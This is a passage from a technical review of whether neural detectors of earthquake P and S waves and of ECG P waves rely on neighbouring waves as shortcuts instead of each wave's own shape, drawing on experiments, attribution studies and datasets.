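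More data can also help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a fixed penalty for a complicated rule and a reduction in loss on every example the rule predicts better. In the example of waves A and B, suppose that learning shape adds a penalty of 1,000 units of loss. Without the order cue, shape lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.562, which offsets the penalty after about 7,600 waves. If the network already uses order, shape lowers the average loss only from 0.0560 to 0.0506, and offsetting the penalty takes about 185,000 waves. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but the ratio between the two numbers of waves, about 24, doesn't depend on it.

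Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using digit shape, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all their experiments. But more data favours the most predictive rule, even if it isn't the intended one. When they added a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks with enough data switched from the digit to the watermark.

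The training procedure also matters, though the evidence is less settled. Li, Gai and Zhang model training examples as players that reinforce either a shortcut or a core feature. In their model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, and training in small batches favours the core feature. This result assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't assume this, and in their proof training favours the shortcut even though it uses batches. In an experiment with coloured digits, Li, Gai and Zhang found that the network's gradients separated the examples mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit after training in batches of 128. Accuracy on ordinary test data was similar (97.1% against 98.1%).

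*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns several features at a more even pace. The test pictures were digits with an added pixel that served as a shortcut. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

Even the result with digits and vehicles may be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the most important components of networks trained on that task generally respond to the vehicles. A network might hold information about a cue even if that information hardly affects its output.

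### What makes a neighbouring wave easy to use

None of these experiments trained an earthquake or heartbeat wave detector to time arrivals, so the following is inference.

Training probably favours the neighbouring cue most when every window contains both waves. In a set like PhaseNet's, the main exceptions to the rule that S comes second would be windows that start between the two waves, and so contain only S. Recordings with only one usable wave would add more exceptions. The texture experiments suggest that any later training has to include such exceptions too. A detector that first learned from varied windows could lose the benefit if it is then fine-tuned on a local catalogue in which every window contains both waves.

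Adding noise is a poor substitute for exceptions because it blurs a wave's shape but usually leaves the order of two strong waves intact, much as the degraded pictures kept their predictive textures. Noise could even increase reliance on the neighbouring cue, since Li, Gai and Zhang found that input noise strengthened the colour shortcut.

The neighbouring wave's size should also matter, because a larger wave is easier to use as a cue. The QRS complex is five to ten times as tall as the heartbeat P wave, which makes it a very easy landmark for a P-wave detector to use. An earthquake S wave is often larger than the P wave before it, so by size alone, a P detector should be more likely than an S detector to rely on the neighbouring wave. Dividing each window by its maximum also makes relative height an easy cue, since using it takes only one threshold, whereas using the balance of sideways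 and vertical motion requires comparing heights across components. A fixed scale for all recordings would avoid this, but inputs from small and large earthquakes would then differ greatly in size.

The neighbour's size and the fixed order of the waves favour the shortcut, but the time between them works against it. Short windows usually exclude the neighbour. Even in a long window, a wave ten seconds away may be harder to use than the target's own motion, which the early layers' kernels cover. A detector could therefore rely on order at stations close to an earthquake, where the waves arrive close together, and on shape at more distant stations.

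## What do earthquake wave detectors rely on?

PhaseNet, the standard design for earthquake detectors, was trained on the kind of data that makes a contrast shortcut easy to learn. Zhu and Beroza took its 779,514 recordings from a Northern California catalogue of 234,117 earthquakes and 889 stations. They kept only recordings with both a P and an S arrival time, so every recording contains both waves, always with the P wave first.

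Besides the order rule, a network can learn other rules from such data that don't depend on how an S wave moves the ground. It can label a rise in shaking as P if the ground was quiet beforehand, and as S if the ground was already shaking. It can also learn that an S wave closely follows every P wave, and raise the S probability at any slight change in the seconds after a P wave. The training set contradicts these rules only where a window cuts off one of the waves.

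On 78,592 test recordings, 94% of PhaseNet's P picks and 85% of its S picks fell within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's time. These scores can't show whether PhaseNet relies on P and S waves appearing together, because the test recordings pair them just as the training recordings do.

Zhu and Beroza also examined a version of the network without skip connections, the links that carry fine detail past the deeper layers. When they plotted the activity of the deepest layer, the inputs formed separate groups for P waves, S waves and noise. They took this as evidence that the network had learned the characteristic features of each wave. But a network that labels waves by order of arrival would also form separate groups, because any network that tells the classes apart has to represent them differently.

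Their synthetic record of eight overlaid earthquakes, starting six seconds apart, is more informative. PhaseNet still distinguished P from S waves in it, which is evidence against the simplest order rule, that only the first burst in a window can be P. But PhaseNet could still have relied on P and S waves alternating if each S wave arrived less than six seconds after its own P wave, because the waves would then have come in the order P, S, P, S.

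### Arrival times as a cue

Networks do make heavy use of the relation between P and S when the input gives it explicitly. Çağlar, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Challenges in Deep Learning of Single-Station Ground Motion Records*, trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a TCN, to estimate the distance to an earthquake from one station's recording. They trained each network twice, once on the three components alone and once with a fourth input channel marking the P and S arrival times. The full dataset had 147,195 recordings from around the world, and a local subset covered the area within 300 kilometres of California. The table gives the average error of the best network in each category.

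| Network | Recordings | Without arrival times | With arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | local | 13.3 km | 4.5 km |
| ResNet | global | 14.8 km | 4.3 km |
| TCN | local | 7.0 km | 1.7 km |
| TCN | global | 3.0 km | 2.6 km |

The 2025 journal version describes this as a strong dependence on the arrival times, and as a sign that methods for learning from the shaking itself are lacking. The dependence is real but hard to call a fault, because the delay between the P and S waves correlates with distance at 0.96 in these data, and seismologists use the same delay to calculate distance.

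The last row of the table fits that conclusion poorly, because the TCN trained on the most data did almost as well without the marked times. An error of 3 kilometres corresponds to a few tenths of a second of delay between the waves, so this network may have learned to find both waves and measure the delay itself, or it may have used some other trace of distance in the waveform. The experiment shows that a network will use the relation between the waves when that relation is easy to read, as the work on availability would predict. But these networks output a distance rather than an arrival time, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector needs the P wave to recognise an S wave.

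Besides its P and S curves, EQTransformer has an output for whether an earthquake is in progress, and the training label for that output depends on both waves. In the benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues, the label began at the P wave and lasted 2.4 times the delay between P and S. Recordings of regional earthquakes on which analysts had marked only one of the waves got no such label, so training treated the earthquake as absent. The ETHZ dataset has many of these recordings. EQTransformer detected earthquakes there slightly less well than PhaseNet, and Münchmeyer and colleagues think this labelling is the likely reason.

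### Sharp changes of amplitude

PhaseNet gives some S waves a score of only about 0.5 even though an analyst can see them clearly and the P score on the same recording is excellent. A detector that relied on the P wave to find the S wave should do well on these recordings, so the failures can help show what PhaseNet uses instead. Huang and colleagues traced them to three causes that act together.

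One cause is that analysts' S times are uncertain, especially at greater distances, where the wave's onset blurs. Another is that the network places its predictions at sharp increases in amplitude. A P wave's onset coincides with such an increase, but an S wave often begins gently and grows strong a little later, so its predicted peak is late as well as low. The last cause is the loss function, which scores each moment separately. It can raise or lower the predicted curve at a given moment, but it cannot shift a misplaced peak in time.

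A short calculation shows how uncertain times lower a peak. The output that minimises cross-entropy at each moment is the average of the labels there. Suppose the labels are bumps of height 1 with a standard deviation of $w$, and that their position relative to the signal varies from recording to recording with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The averaged bump then has the height

$$h = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

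Zhu and Beroza's labels have $w = 0.1$ seconds. A variation of 0.17 seconds in the label positions is enough to lower the peak to 0.5, without any contribution from the P wave. Huang and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation that removed the neural network and let gradient descent adjust the output values directly. They drew label positions from distributions of different widths, and wider distributions gave lower and flatter peaks. Lopsided distributions moved the peak sideways, but only when the distributions were also wide.

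A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that an S wave certainly arrived but its timing is uncertain, or that it may not have arrived at all. *Divide and conquer* (Park, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training one model to estimate whether a wave is present and another to estimate when it arrived.

Huang and colleagues kept a single model and changed the loss. They call it shape-aware, referring to the shape of the output curve rather than the wave. A second network, the discriminator, receives the waveform together with a set of P, S and noise curves, and learns to distinguish curves made from analysts' labels from those PhaseNet produces. PhaseNet learns to produce curves that the discriminator misclassifies as label-based, while still fitting the labels through a cross-entropy term with a weight of 4,000 in the combined loss. The discriminator can easily identify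 low or flattened peaks as artificial, so PhaseNet learns to produce full ones.

The new version, trained on 699,980 samples from the Italian dataset INSTANCE, made 64% more effective S detections. A detection is effective if it peaks above 0.7 within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's time. Many of the recovered waves already had a peak at the right time that was too low to count, so some of the gain comes from taller peaks and not from better recognition of S waves. Huang and colleagues accept that precision may fall when measured against conventional catalogues. In their examples, the new version also mistimed a regional earthquake and missed the smaller of two earthquakes in one window. PhaseNet trained on the discriminator's output alone produced much the same curves for every input.

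This diagnosis is good evidence that PhaseNet depends on an S wave's surroundings, because an increase in amplitude is relative to what came before, which for an S wave is usually the P wave's coda. But it doesn't show that PhaseNet depends on the order of the waves or on the P wave's onset, and nothing in the study indicates that the S score would fall if the P wave were missing.

The remedy might even introduce a contrast shortcut. The discriminator evaluates the P and S curves together. If most of the labels it learns from contain one bump of each kind, it will classify a P bump without an S bump as artificial. PhaseNet could then score better with the discriminator by adding an S bump to every P bump. Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

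### Where the window begins and ends

A detector's scores depend on how a user cuts the window, which suggests that it doesn't recognise each wave by its own shape alone. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022), in *Caution*, report that even a small change to the input, such as filtering or cutting the recording differently, can change which arrivals a network picks, sometimes substantially. The older STA/LTA method, which compares the average amplitude over a short recent stretch with that over a longer one, doesn't have this problem.

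The remedy in *Making Phase-Picking Neural Networks More Consistent and Interpretable* changes both the training and the network. Each training batch consists of a single waveform in a series of shifted positions. This alone made the scores of a widely used detector significantly more consistent on recordings of the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California. The researchers also added an antialiasing filter, which smooths a signal before samples are dropped, at the layers where the network shortens and lengthens its input. With both changes, the scores also rose with the signal-to-noise ratio, so a high score better indicated a clear wave.

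Sliding a window also changes where a wave falls relative to the steps by which the network shortens its input, so the inconsistency may not come from a contrast shortcut. PhaseNet shortens the input by a factor of 256 over four stages. Only a shift by a multiple of 256 samples (2.56 seconds) keeps a wave in the same position relative to all of these steps. A shift of a tenth of a second can therefore change the score even when both waves stay entirely inside the window.

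The effect of the shifted batches on a contrast shortcut would depend on the size of the shifts. Small shifts train the network to ignore its own step positions. Shifts large enough to push the P wave out of the window would also give the network exceptions to the usual order, in which the P wave comes before the S wave.

### Vertical and horizontal motion

The best evidence for an own-shape rule comes from *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed, 2025). They applied a trained PhaseNet to about 10,000 windows recorded during hydraulic fracturing in British Columbia. Half of the windows contained a small earthquake and half contained only noise. They classified a window as an earthquake if the P or S probability exceeded a threshold anywhere in it.

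They began with Grad-CAM, which produces an attribution map. The map gives each part of the input a score that is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. Grad-CAM computes it by weighting the activity in the network's last convolutional layer by how strongly the output responds to that activity. For a clear earthquake, the map had a sharp peak around the P arrival and a weaker one near the S arrival. For noise, it was faint and scattered. The network evidently responds to the arrivals rather than to something incidental elsewhere in the window. The map can't show much more than that, because the activity at the S arrival already combines information from the seconds around it.

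Their other method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's result among its players. Here the players are the components: east ($E$), north ($N$) and vertical ($Z$). Abdullin and colleagues set the components to zero in all eight possible combinations and recorded the highest P probability in the window each time, then did the same for S. If $V_{EZ}$ is the result with only the east and vertical components present, and $V_0$ the result with none, the contribution of the vertical component is

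$$\phi_Z = \tfrac{1}{3}(V_Z - V_0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(V_{EZ} - V_E) + \tfrac{1}{6}(V_{NZ} - V_N) + \tfrac{1}{3}(V_{ENZ} - V_{EN})$$

This is the average change from adding the vertical component, taken over every order in which the three components could be added. The table gives the average size of each component's contribution in windows with an earthquake, and the share of those windows in which it was the largest of the three.

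| Component | P: average | P: largest in | S: average | S: largest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.31 | 15% | 0.36 | 51% |
| North | 0.33 | 35% | 0.33 | 46% |
| Vertical | 0.30 | 50% | 0.19 | 4% |

Abdullin and colleagues conclude that P picks rely on vertical motion and S picks on horizontal motion, as the physics of the two waves would suggest. The evidence supports the S claim well but the P claim much less, since the three averages for P are nearly equal and the vertical one is the smallest. The vertical component ranked first for P in half of the earthquake windows, but it also ranked first in 51% of the noise windows, which contained no P wave.

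Removing the vertical component did not lower the network's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of earthquakes found. The score was 0.972 without the vertical component, 0.964 with all three components, and 0.882 with the vertical component alone. These scores measure only whether the network found an earthquake, and an S wave was enough for that, so they don't show whether it still found the P wave.

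The S result is consistent with a rule based on the wave's own shape, since sideways motion is a property of the S wave itself and a network needs the horizontal components to use it. But S waves are also larger on those components, so a detector that simply picked out the second burst, or the bigger one, would also find it most easily there and would produce a similar table.

The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because zeroing a component removes both waves from it at once. The score is also the highest probability anywhere in the window, so a high P score without the vertical component might come from a peak at the S wave. The earthquakes were about 2 kilometres deep, under sensors spread over some 100 square kilometres, so for an earthquake beneath the array the S wave followed the P wave within about a second. Both waves fit inside PhaseNet's effective receptive field even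 if it is only 4 seconds long. The study therefore doesn't show whether PhaseNet would still find the P wave without the S wave.

Abdullin and colleagues then used the contributions for detection by averaging the six values for a window, three for P and three for S, and accepting an earthquake if the average exceeded 0.18. On 4,500 earthquakes and 4,500 noise windows, this reduced missed earthquakes from 186 to 140 but raised false alarms from 45 to 50. The rule also makes the decision depend on both waves. For example, if a lone P wave had the average P contributions from the table and S contributions of 0.02 each, as in noise, the mean would be $(0.31 + 0.33 + 0.30 + 3 \times 0.02)/6 \approx 0.17$, and the rule would reject it.

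### Windows with one wave in view

Using a window too short to hold both waves comes closer to removing the neighbouring wave. Ross and colleagues tested their 4-second detector on 1.1 million windows it had not trained on. For both waves, more than 99% of its detections were correct at almost any threshold, and at most thresholds it found between 96% and 99% of the waves. The arrival was at the centre of the window, so an S window began only two seconds before the S wave. If the P wave arrived earlier than that, its onset lay outside the window. The detector still told P from S in those windows, where it could not have done so by counting waves.

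The network could have used the coda, however. In the first half of an S window the ground is already shaking, while a P window begins with quiet ground. That difference separates most P waves from most S waves without using the direction of motion. Ross and colleagues think the network probably uses the ground's motion before and after the arrival, along with some frequency information. Their result makes it unlikely that a detector needs to see the P wave's onset, but it is little evidence of whether one needs the coda.

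The benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues does not supply the missing test. Its task of telling P from S uses 10-second windows with exactly one arrival, but the detectors could also use the recording beyond those 10 seconds, so the input to PhaseNet and EQTransformer could often still include the other wave.

The scores help explain EQTransformer's advantage in this task, which Münchmeyer and colleagues attribute to wider context. On the five datasets of regional earthquakes, the average correlation with the true labels was 0.98 for EQTransformer, 0.95 for the network of Ross and colleagues and 0.94 for PhaseNet. On the two datasets made up mostly of distant earthquakes, the averages were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.66. Most of EQTransformer's lead comes from earthquakes so far away that the S wave follows the P wave by minutes, and even a 60-second window can't hold both. For these earthquakes, the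 benefit of context must usually come from something other than the neighbouring wave, such as a longer view of a slow signal. On regional earthquakes, the neighbouring wave could contribute to EQTransformer's lead, but that lead is only 0.02 to 0.04.

One experiment removes P or S arrival times, but only after detection, before a program called an associator groups the arrival times from many stations into earthquakes. *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (2025) deleted 20, 40 and 60% of the arrival times, chosen at random from both kinds of wave, to imitate stations that report only one of the pair. The best two associators, GENIE and PyOcto, kept scores above 0.8 throughout, which suggests they can still work well when a detector misses one wave of a pair. But the experiment didn't change the recordings, so it can't show why a detector would miss a wave.

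A literature search found no experiment that deletes, mutes or moves one of the two waves in a recording and then reruns a standard earthquake detector, and none that tests such a detector on windows containing only an S wave. Researchers could take recordings with clear P and S waves, replace one wave with noise from the same station, and compare the detector's score for the other wave before and after. Doing this once with the original scaling and once with recalculated scaling would show whether a change in score comes from removing the wave or from rescaling the recording.

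## What do heartbeat wave detectors rely on?

Heart disease creates natural experiments that are rare in earthquake recordings. Some patients have no P wave, some have one that comes unusually early or late, and some have P waves with no QRS complex after them. A detector's errors on such recordings are clues to whether it finds the P wave by its shape or by its place in the beat.

### Why position is such a good cue

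The P and T waves look alike, but they lie on opposite sides of the QRS complex, which detectors almost never miss. The neural network behind *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* found the start of the QRS complex with a recall (the share of real waves it found) and a precision (the share of its detections that were real) of 0.999. For the start of the P wave, recall was 0.972 and precision was 0.942. Once a network has located the QRS complex in an ordinary beat, it can tell the P and T waves apart by position alone.

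Hand-written programs use position explicitly. The program in *Reliable P wave detection in pathological ECG signals* (Saclova, Nemcova and colleagues, 2022) first locates the QRS complexes, then uses their positions to find the T waves and the ordinary P waves. To handle exceptions, it checks for atrial fibrillation before searching for P waves, and a separate step looks for P waves that have lost their link to the QRS complexes. In *Robust electrocardiogram delineation model for automatic morphological abnormality interpretation*, Nurmaini, Darmawahyuni and colleagues (2023) argue that P waves are so low and so easily confused with noise that software must use the QRS complex and the T wave to narrow the search.

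Some neural detectors apply a position rule after the network has run. Joung, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Based ECG Segmentation for Delineation of Diverse Arrhythmias*, keep only the longest stretch labelled P and the longest labelled T between two consecutive QRS complexes. The network could also learn such a rule. It receives 500 samples per second, has kernels 9 samples wide, and works at five levels, halving the signal's length from one to the next. Even with a single convolution per level, its receptive field would be 264 samples, or 0.53 seconds. An output in the middle of a P wave can therefore depend on about a quarter of a second of signal on either side, enough to include the start of the QRS complex.

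### P waves in unusual places

Joung and colleagues collected 1,557 ten-second recordings from a hospital in Seoul, covering many kinds of abnormal rhythm, and cardiologists marked the waves. They trained one network on 1,032 of these recordings and another, with the same settings, on LUDB, a public set of 200 recordings that many researchers use for this purpose. They then tested both networks on the other 525 Seoul recordings. The table gives the F1 scores for the start of the P wave, averaged over 20 repetitions. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 0.15 seconds of the cardiologists' mark.

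| Rhythm | What is unusual | Trained on LUDB | Trained on varied rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | nothing | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Bundle branch block | the QRS complex is wide | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | the P wave comes too long before the QRS complex | 90.5% | 95.9% |
| Sinus tachycardia | the heart beats fast, so the P wave follows closely on the previous T wave | 81.5% | 97.2% |

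The network trained on LUDB did well when the QRS complex had an unusual shape but the P wave was in its usual place, and much worse when the P wave was in an unusual place. A network that relies partly on position would be expected to do this. In one recording with both a fast rhythm and first-degree block, it found some P waves but missed those in the shorter gaps between QRS complexes.

The pattern has other possible explanations. A P wave that comes soon after a T wave may overlap it, so the P wave's visible shape changes as well as its position. LUDB also has only four recordings of sinus tachycardia, so the network had little chance to learn what P waves look like at that heart rate. The network trained on varied rhythms recovered most of the loss, but it could have done so by learning more positions, more shapes or both.

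Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The network trained on LUDB still performed well on LUDB and on the QT database, another public dataset, because both contain few fast rhythms.

### False P waves in fibrillation and flutter

The electrical activity of the atria is disorganised in atrial fibrillation and regular but much too fast in atrial flutter. In both, small fibrillatory or flutter waves replace the P waves, which are the detector's target, while the neighbouring QRS complexes and T waves remain.

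The network trained on varied rhythms marked an average of 62 false P waves in 1,437 beats of fibrillation (4.3%) and 34 in 540 beats of flutter (6.3%). Joung and colleagues also report many false P waves from the network trained on LUDB, which has 15 recordings of fibrillation and three of flutter.

In fibrillation, the QRS complexes and T waves still mark where a P wave would normally be, so a false P wave suggests that the network uses position. If it does, a slight bump in that place may be enough to trigger a detection. But the network can't be using position alone, because a detector that put a P wave before every QRS complex would have made about 1,437 errors in fibrillation instead of 62.

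A rule based on shape could also make these errors, since fibrillatory waves can mimic P waves, as Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) note in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*. The timing of the errors would help separate the two explanations. False P waves caused by position should cluster 0.12 to 0.2 seconds before the QRS complex, whereas those caused by shape should occur throughout the gap between beats. Joung and colleagues report only the number of errors, and their software, which keeps at most one P wave per gap, would have deleted some of the scattered ones.

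An earlier detector also erred towards finding too many P waves. In *ECG-DELNET*, Jimenez-Perez, Alcaine and Camara (2020) trained a network on the QT database. It found 98.7% of P waves, but about one in ten of its P wave detections was false, compared with fewer than one in fifty of its T wave detections. They had left out the database's only recording of flutter, reasoning that a network can't learn a pattern from one example. That is reasonable, but it removed one of the few exceptions to the rule that a P wave comes before the QRS complex.

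To reduce the false P waves, Joung and colleagues added a branch to their network that classifies the rhythm of the whole recording as fibrillation or flutter, or as neither. They trained both parts together by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{waves}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rhythm}}$$

If the branch detects fibrillation or flutter, the software deletes every P wave in the recording. False P waves fell from 62 to 14 in fibrillation and from 34 to 2 in flutter. Across all rhythms, precision for the start of the P wave rose from 97.5% to 98.7%, and recall barely changed (95.4% against 95.3%).

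The gain could come from the joint training, which changes the weights that both parts share, or from the deletion. In an example from Joung and colleagues, the jointly trained network still marked several false P waves, which the software then deleted. Deletion makes the output depend even more on the surroundings, without making the network any better at recognizing the shape of a P wave. This helps as long as the rhythm stays the same throughout the recording. If fibrillation stopped halfway through, the software could delete the real P waves that followed. Joung and colleagues therefore recommend deletion mainly for short recordings without a change of rhythm.

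Later researchers have combined the two tasks more closely. *Explainable electrocardiogram interpretation using deep learning–based semantic segmentation* (2026) describes a single network, trained on 1,931 annotated ECGs, that divides each recording into 20 classes of wave and rhythm. Some evidence also suggests that a network can handle these rhythms without a rhythm branch. Nurmaini and colleagues report that their detector's output led to the right reading for all 14 fibrillation recordings and all three flutter recordings they tested, but 17 recordings are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

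### P waves with no QRS complex after them

In some forms of atrioventricular block, the atria activate normally but the signal doesn't always reach the ventricles. This produces a P wave with no QRS complex after it, called a blocked or non-conducted P wave. In high-grade second-degree block, every second P wave or more is blocked, according to MSD Manuals' *Atrioventricular Block*. This comes closest of all the natural experiments to removing the neighbouring wave, the QRS complex, while leaving the target P wave in place.

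The network behind *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* often misses these P waves even when they are clearly visible, as in one recording shown in the paper.

This looks like a contrast shortcut, but the training labels may explain it, even if the network had no tendency to favour the easier cue. The network was trained on LUDB, whose annotators systematically left blocked P waves unmarked. A bump shaped like a P wave but with no QRS complex after it therefore counted as background. On recordings with blocked P waves, a network that recognised P waves by shape alone would have had a higher loss than one that also required a QRS complex after them.

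The missing labels also affect the test scores. When the network finds no P wave between two QRS complexes, the software uses a template to search for one. A candidate must last at least 60 milliseconds, exceed 5% of the height of the adjacent QRS complex, and point the same way as the patient's other P waves. The search raised recall for the start of the P wave from 0.972 to 0.978 but lowered precision from 0.942 to 0.934. The researchers attribute the lower precision to real P waves that LUDB doesn't mark. Anyone comparing the two versions by precision alone would choose the one without the search, which misses blocked P waves.

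Joung and colleagues' software can't report a blocked P wave if it finds a longer P wave in the same gap. They acknowledge this limitation and point out that it is common among neural detectors.

Blocked P waves are still an imperfect test because the disease also changes the rhythm and a blocked P wave may overlap a T wave. Deleting only the QRS complexes from an ordinary recording would avoid both problems, but a literature search found no study that did this and then reran a P-wave or T-wave detector. The search did not cover pulse waves measured at the wrist or finger, or the brain's responses to stimuli, so comparable tests may exist there.

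One related experiment suggests that the signal before the QRS complex is informative even without the complex itself. *A new deep learning algorithm of 12-lead electrocardiogram for identifying atrial fibrillation* (2021) concerns patients who have episodes of fibrillation but whose rhythm was normal during the recording. The researchers gave a network the stretch of signal leading up to the start of the QRS complex and varied its length between 20 and 180 samples. Accuracy was best at about 120 samples, or 240 milliseconds, just long enough to cover the P wave. But the network's task was to identify patients, not to find the P wave, and the researchers had already fixed the P wave's position by ending every stretch at the QRS complex.

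### A visible P wave as evidence against fibrillation

Classifiers that diagnose fibrillation output a probability for the whole recording instead of marking waves, but they still show how a network uses the P wave. Bender and colleagues examined a published classifier trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service. They ran it on 200 normal recordings, 200 with fibrillation and 200 with left bundle branch block, all from Chinese hospitals, and repeated the analysis on German recordings.

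To find out which parts of a recording affected the output, they used integrated gradients. This method compares the recording $x$ with a baseline $\tilde{x}$, here a flat line at zero, and gives each sample $i$ the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's output for one diagnosis. The formula fades the recording in from the flat line and adds up how strongly the output responds to each sample along the way. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, so a positive score counts towards the diagnosis and a negative one against it. Bender and colleagues took $f$ before the final step that turns it into a probability, which makes it the logarithm of the odds. They then averaged the scores over all the beats in each group.

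In normal recordings, the P wave had strongly negative scores for fibrillation. Bender and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat a visible P wave as a sign that fibrillation is absent. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* (2025) shows a similar example from another network, in which the explanation highlighted the P wave before each QRS complex as the reason for ruling out fibrillation.

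A feature that never belongs to a class can still be strong evidence about that class. Suppose a clear P wave is visible in 95% of recordings without fibrillation and in 2% of those with it. Finding one multiplies the odds of fibrillation by $0.02/0.95 \approx 1/48$, and finding none multiplies them by $0.98/0.05 \approx 20$. The natural logarithms of these factors are −3.9 and +3.0, so the presence of a P wave is stronger evidence than its absence. The network's scores had a similar imbalance, with the negative scores in normal recordings larger in magnitude than the positive scores in fibrillation.

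This resembles the exclusion rule described earlier, in which a detector labels every wave without B's shape as an A. But doctors define fibrillation partly by exclusion, using irregular gaps between beats and the absence of P waves as diagnostic criteria. A network that counts a P wave against fibrillation is therefore applying one of these criteria. Noise can also hide P waves, and the irregular rhythm is then needed to tell fibrillation from a poor recording.

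Some diagnostic criteria depend on the contrast between neighbouring waves. In left bundle branch block, the T wave points the opposite way from the QRS complex. Bender and colleagues found that a T wave pointing the same way counted clearly against this diagnosis, while one pointing the opposite way counted only slightly in its favour. Other diagnoses depend on comparing neighbouring beats. As Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepArrhythmia*, extra beats that start in the ventricles and those that start above them can both come early and be followed by a pause. Doctors often tell them apart by whether the QRS complex resembles those of the normal beats nearby.

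The scores show that the signal around the P wave affects the diagnosis, but not whether the network recognises the wave's shape or responds to any bump there. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't separate the effect of a QRS complex's shape from that of its distance to the next one. *Signal or noise?* (2026) reports that such maps can differ considerably between networks trained on the same data.

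### Altering one part of the beat

Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) tested the same Brazilian network in *Explaining black-box automatic electrocardiogram classification to cardiologists*. They used a program called NeuroKit to mark the waves in each recording, then added random noise to one feature at a time and averaged the network's output over 499 runs. They counted a feature as important if the averaged output gave a different diagnosis. The table gives the results for two diagnoses on a scale from 0 to 1, which appears to be the share of recordings in which the feature was important.

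| Disturbed feature | Fibrillation (10 recordings) | First-degree block (30 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Interval from P wave to QRS complex | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QRS complex | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Interval from QRS complex to end of T wave | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| T wave | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heart rate | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Rhythm | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The zero for the P wave in fibrillation doesn't contradict Bender and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Recordings of fibrillation have no P wave to disturb, and random noise doesn't create one. Testing whether a P wave counts against fibrillation would have required inserting clear P waves into these recordings. The experiment does show that the diagnosis depended on the spacing of the beats.

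The result for first-degree block is more surprising, because the diagnosis depends on the delay between the P wave and the QRS complex, yet noise on the QRS complex often changed the diagnosis and noise on the P wave never did. The network may locate the delay mainly from the QRS complex, which is larger, or the noise may have been too weak to hide the P wave. Some of the noise may also have landed in the wrong place, because NeuroKit marked the waves, and a version of it had a precision of only 0.76 for P waves in the tests for *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*. Marking errors could also explain why fibrillation, which has no P waves, received a score of 0.30 for the interval that starts with a P wave.

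Pacemakers allow a test in which the rhythm changes but the fibrillation remains, because a pacemaker can mask the irregular rhythm by making the ventricles beat regularly. Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification*, ran the Brazilian network on American hospital recordings from patients with and without fibrillation and with and without a pacemaker, 541 in each of the four groups. They matched the patients without fibrillation to those with it by age and sex.

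| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Share of fibrillation cases found | 63% | 42% |
| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 95% | 96% |

The network missed 312 of the 541 fibrillation cases with a pacemaker, compared with 200 without one. This is consistent with it relying heavily on irregular rhythm, as the noise experiment suggests. Integrated gradients suggest that it also used the part of the signal where the P wave usually appears. In patients with pacemakers, the scores were 71% smaller overall in missed cases than in detected ones, but only 31% smaller around the P wave, where the evidence against fibrillation was stronger. Graf and colleagues suggest that this part of the signal was particularly important in the missed cases.

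Other differences between the patient groups could contribute to the result. The diagnoses came from hospital codes, which don't guarantee that the pacemaker was active, or that the heart was fibrillating, during the ten seconds recorded. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been correct readings of a normal rhythm.

A more recent method, presented in *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024), creates altered heartbeats using a generator network that produces realistic ECGs. Jang (2025) describes how an encoder converts a real recording into a list of numbers $w$, and the generator $G$ converts $w$ back into an ECG, $G(w)$. The method changes $w$ until the classifier's output for $G(w)$ rises or falls. Comparing the new ECG with the original shows which changes accompanied the different diagnosis.

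Jang and colleagues applied this to a fibrillation classifier trained on a German dataset of 21,799 ECGs, 1,514 of them with fibrillation. As the probability of fibrillation rose, the P waves disappeared and the gaps between beats became irregular. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a journal abstract, with both changes significant (p < 0.01).

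The altered beats match the textbook description, but they don't show that the classifier uses both signs. In real ECGs, missing P waves and irregular rhythm usually occur together, so a generator that has learned to produce realistic ECGs will tend to change them together. So even if the classifier used only the rhythm, the generated ECGs could lose their P waves too. Testing the signs separately would require removing the P waves while keeping the beats evenly spaced, and making the spacing irregular while keeping the P waves.

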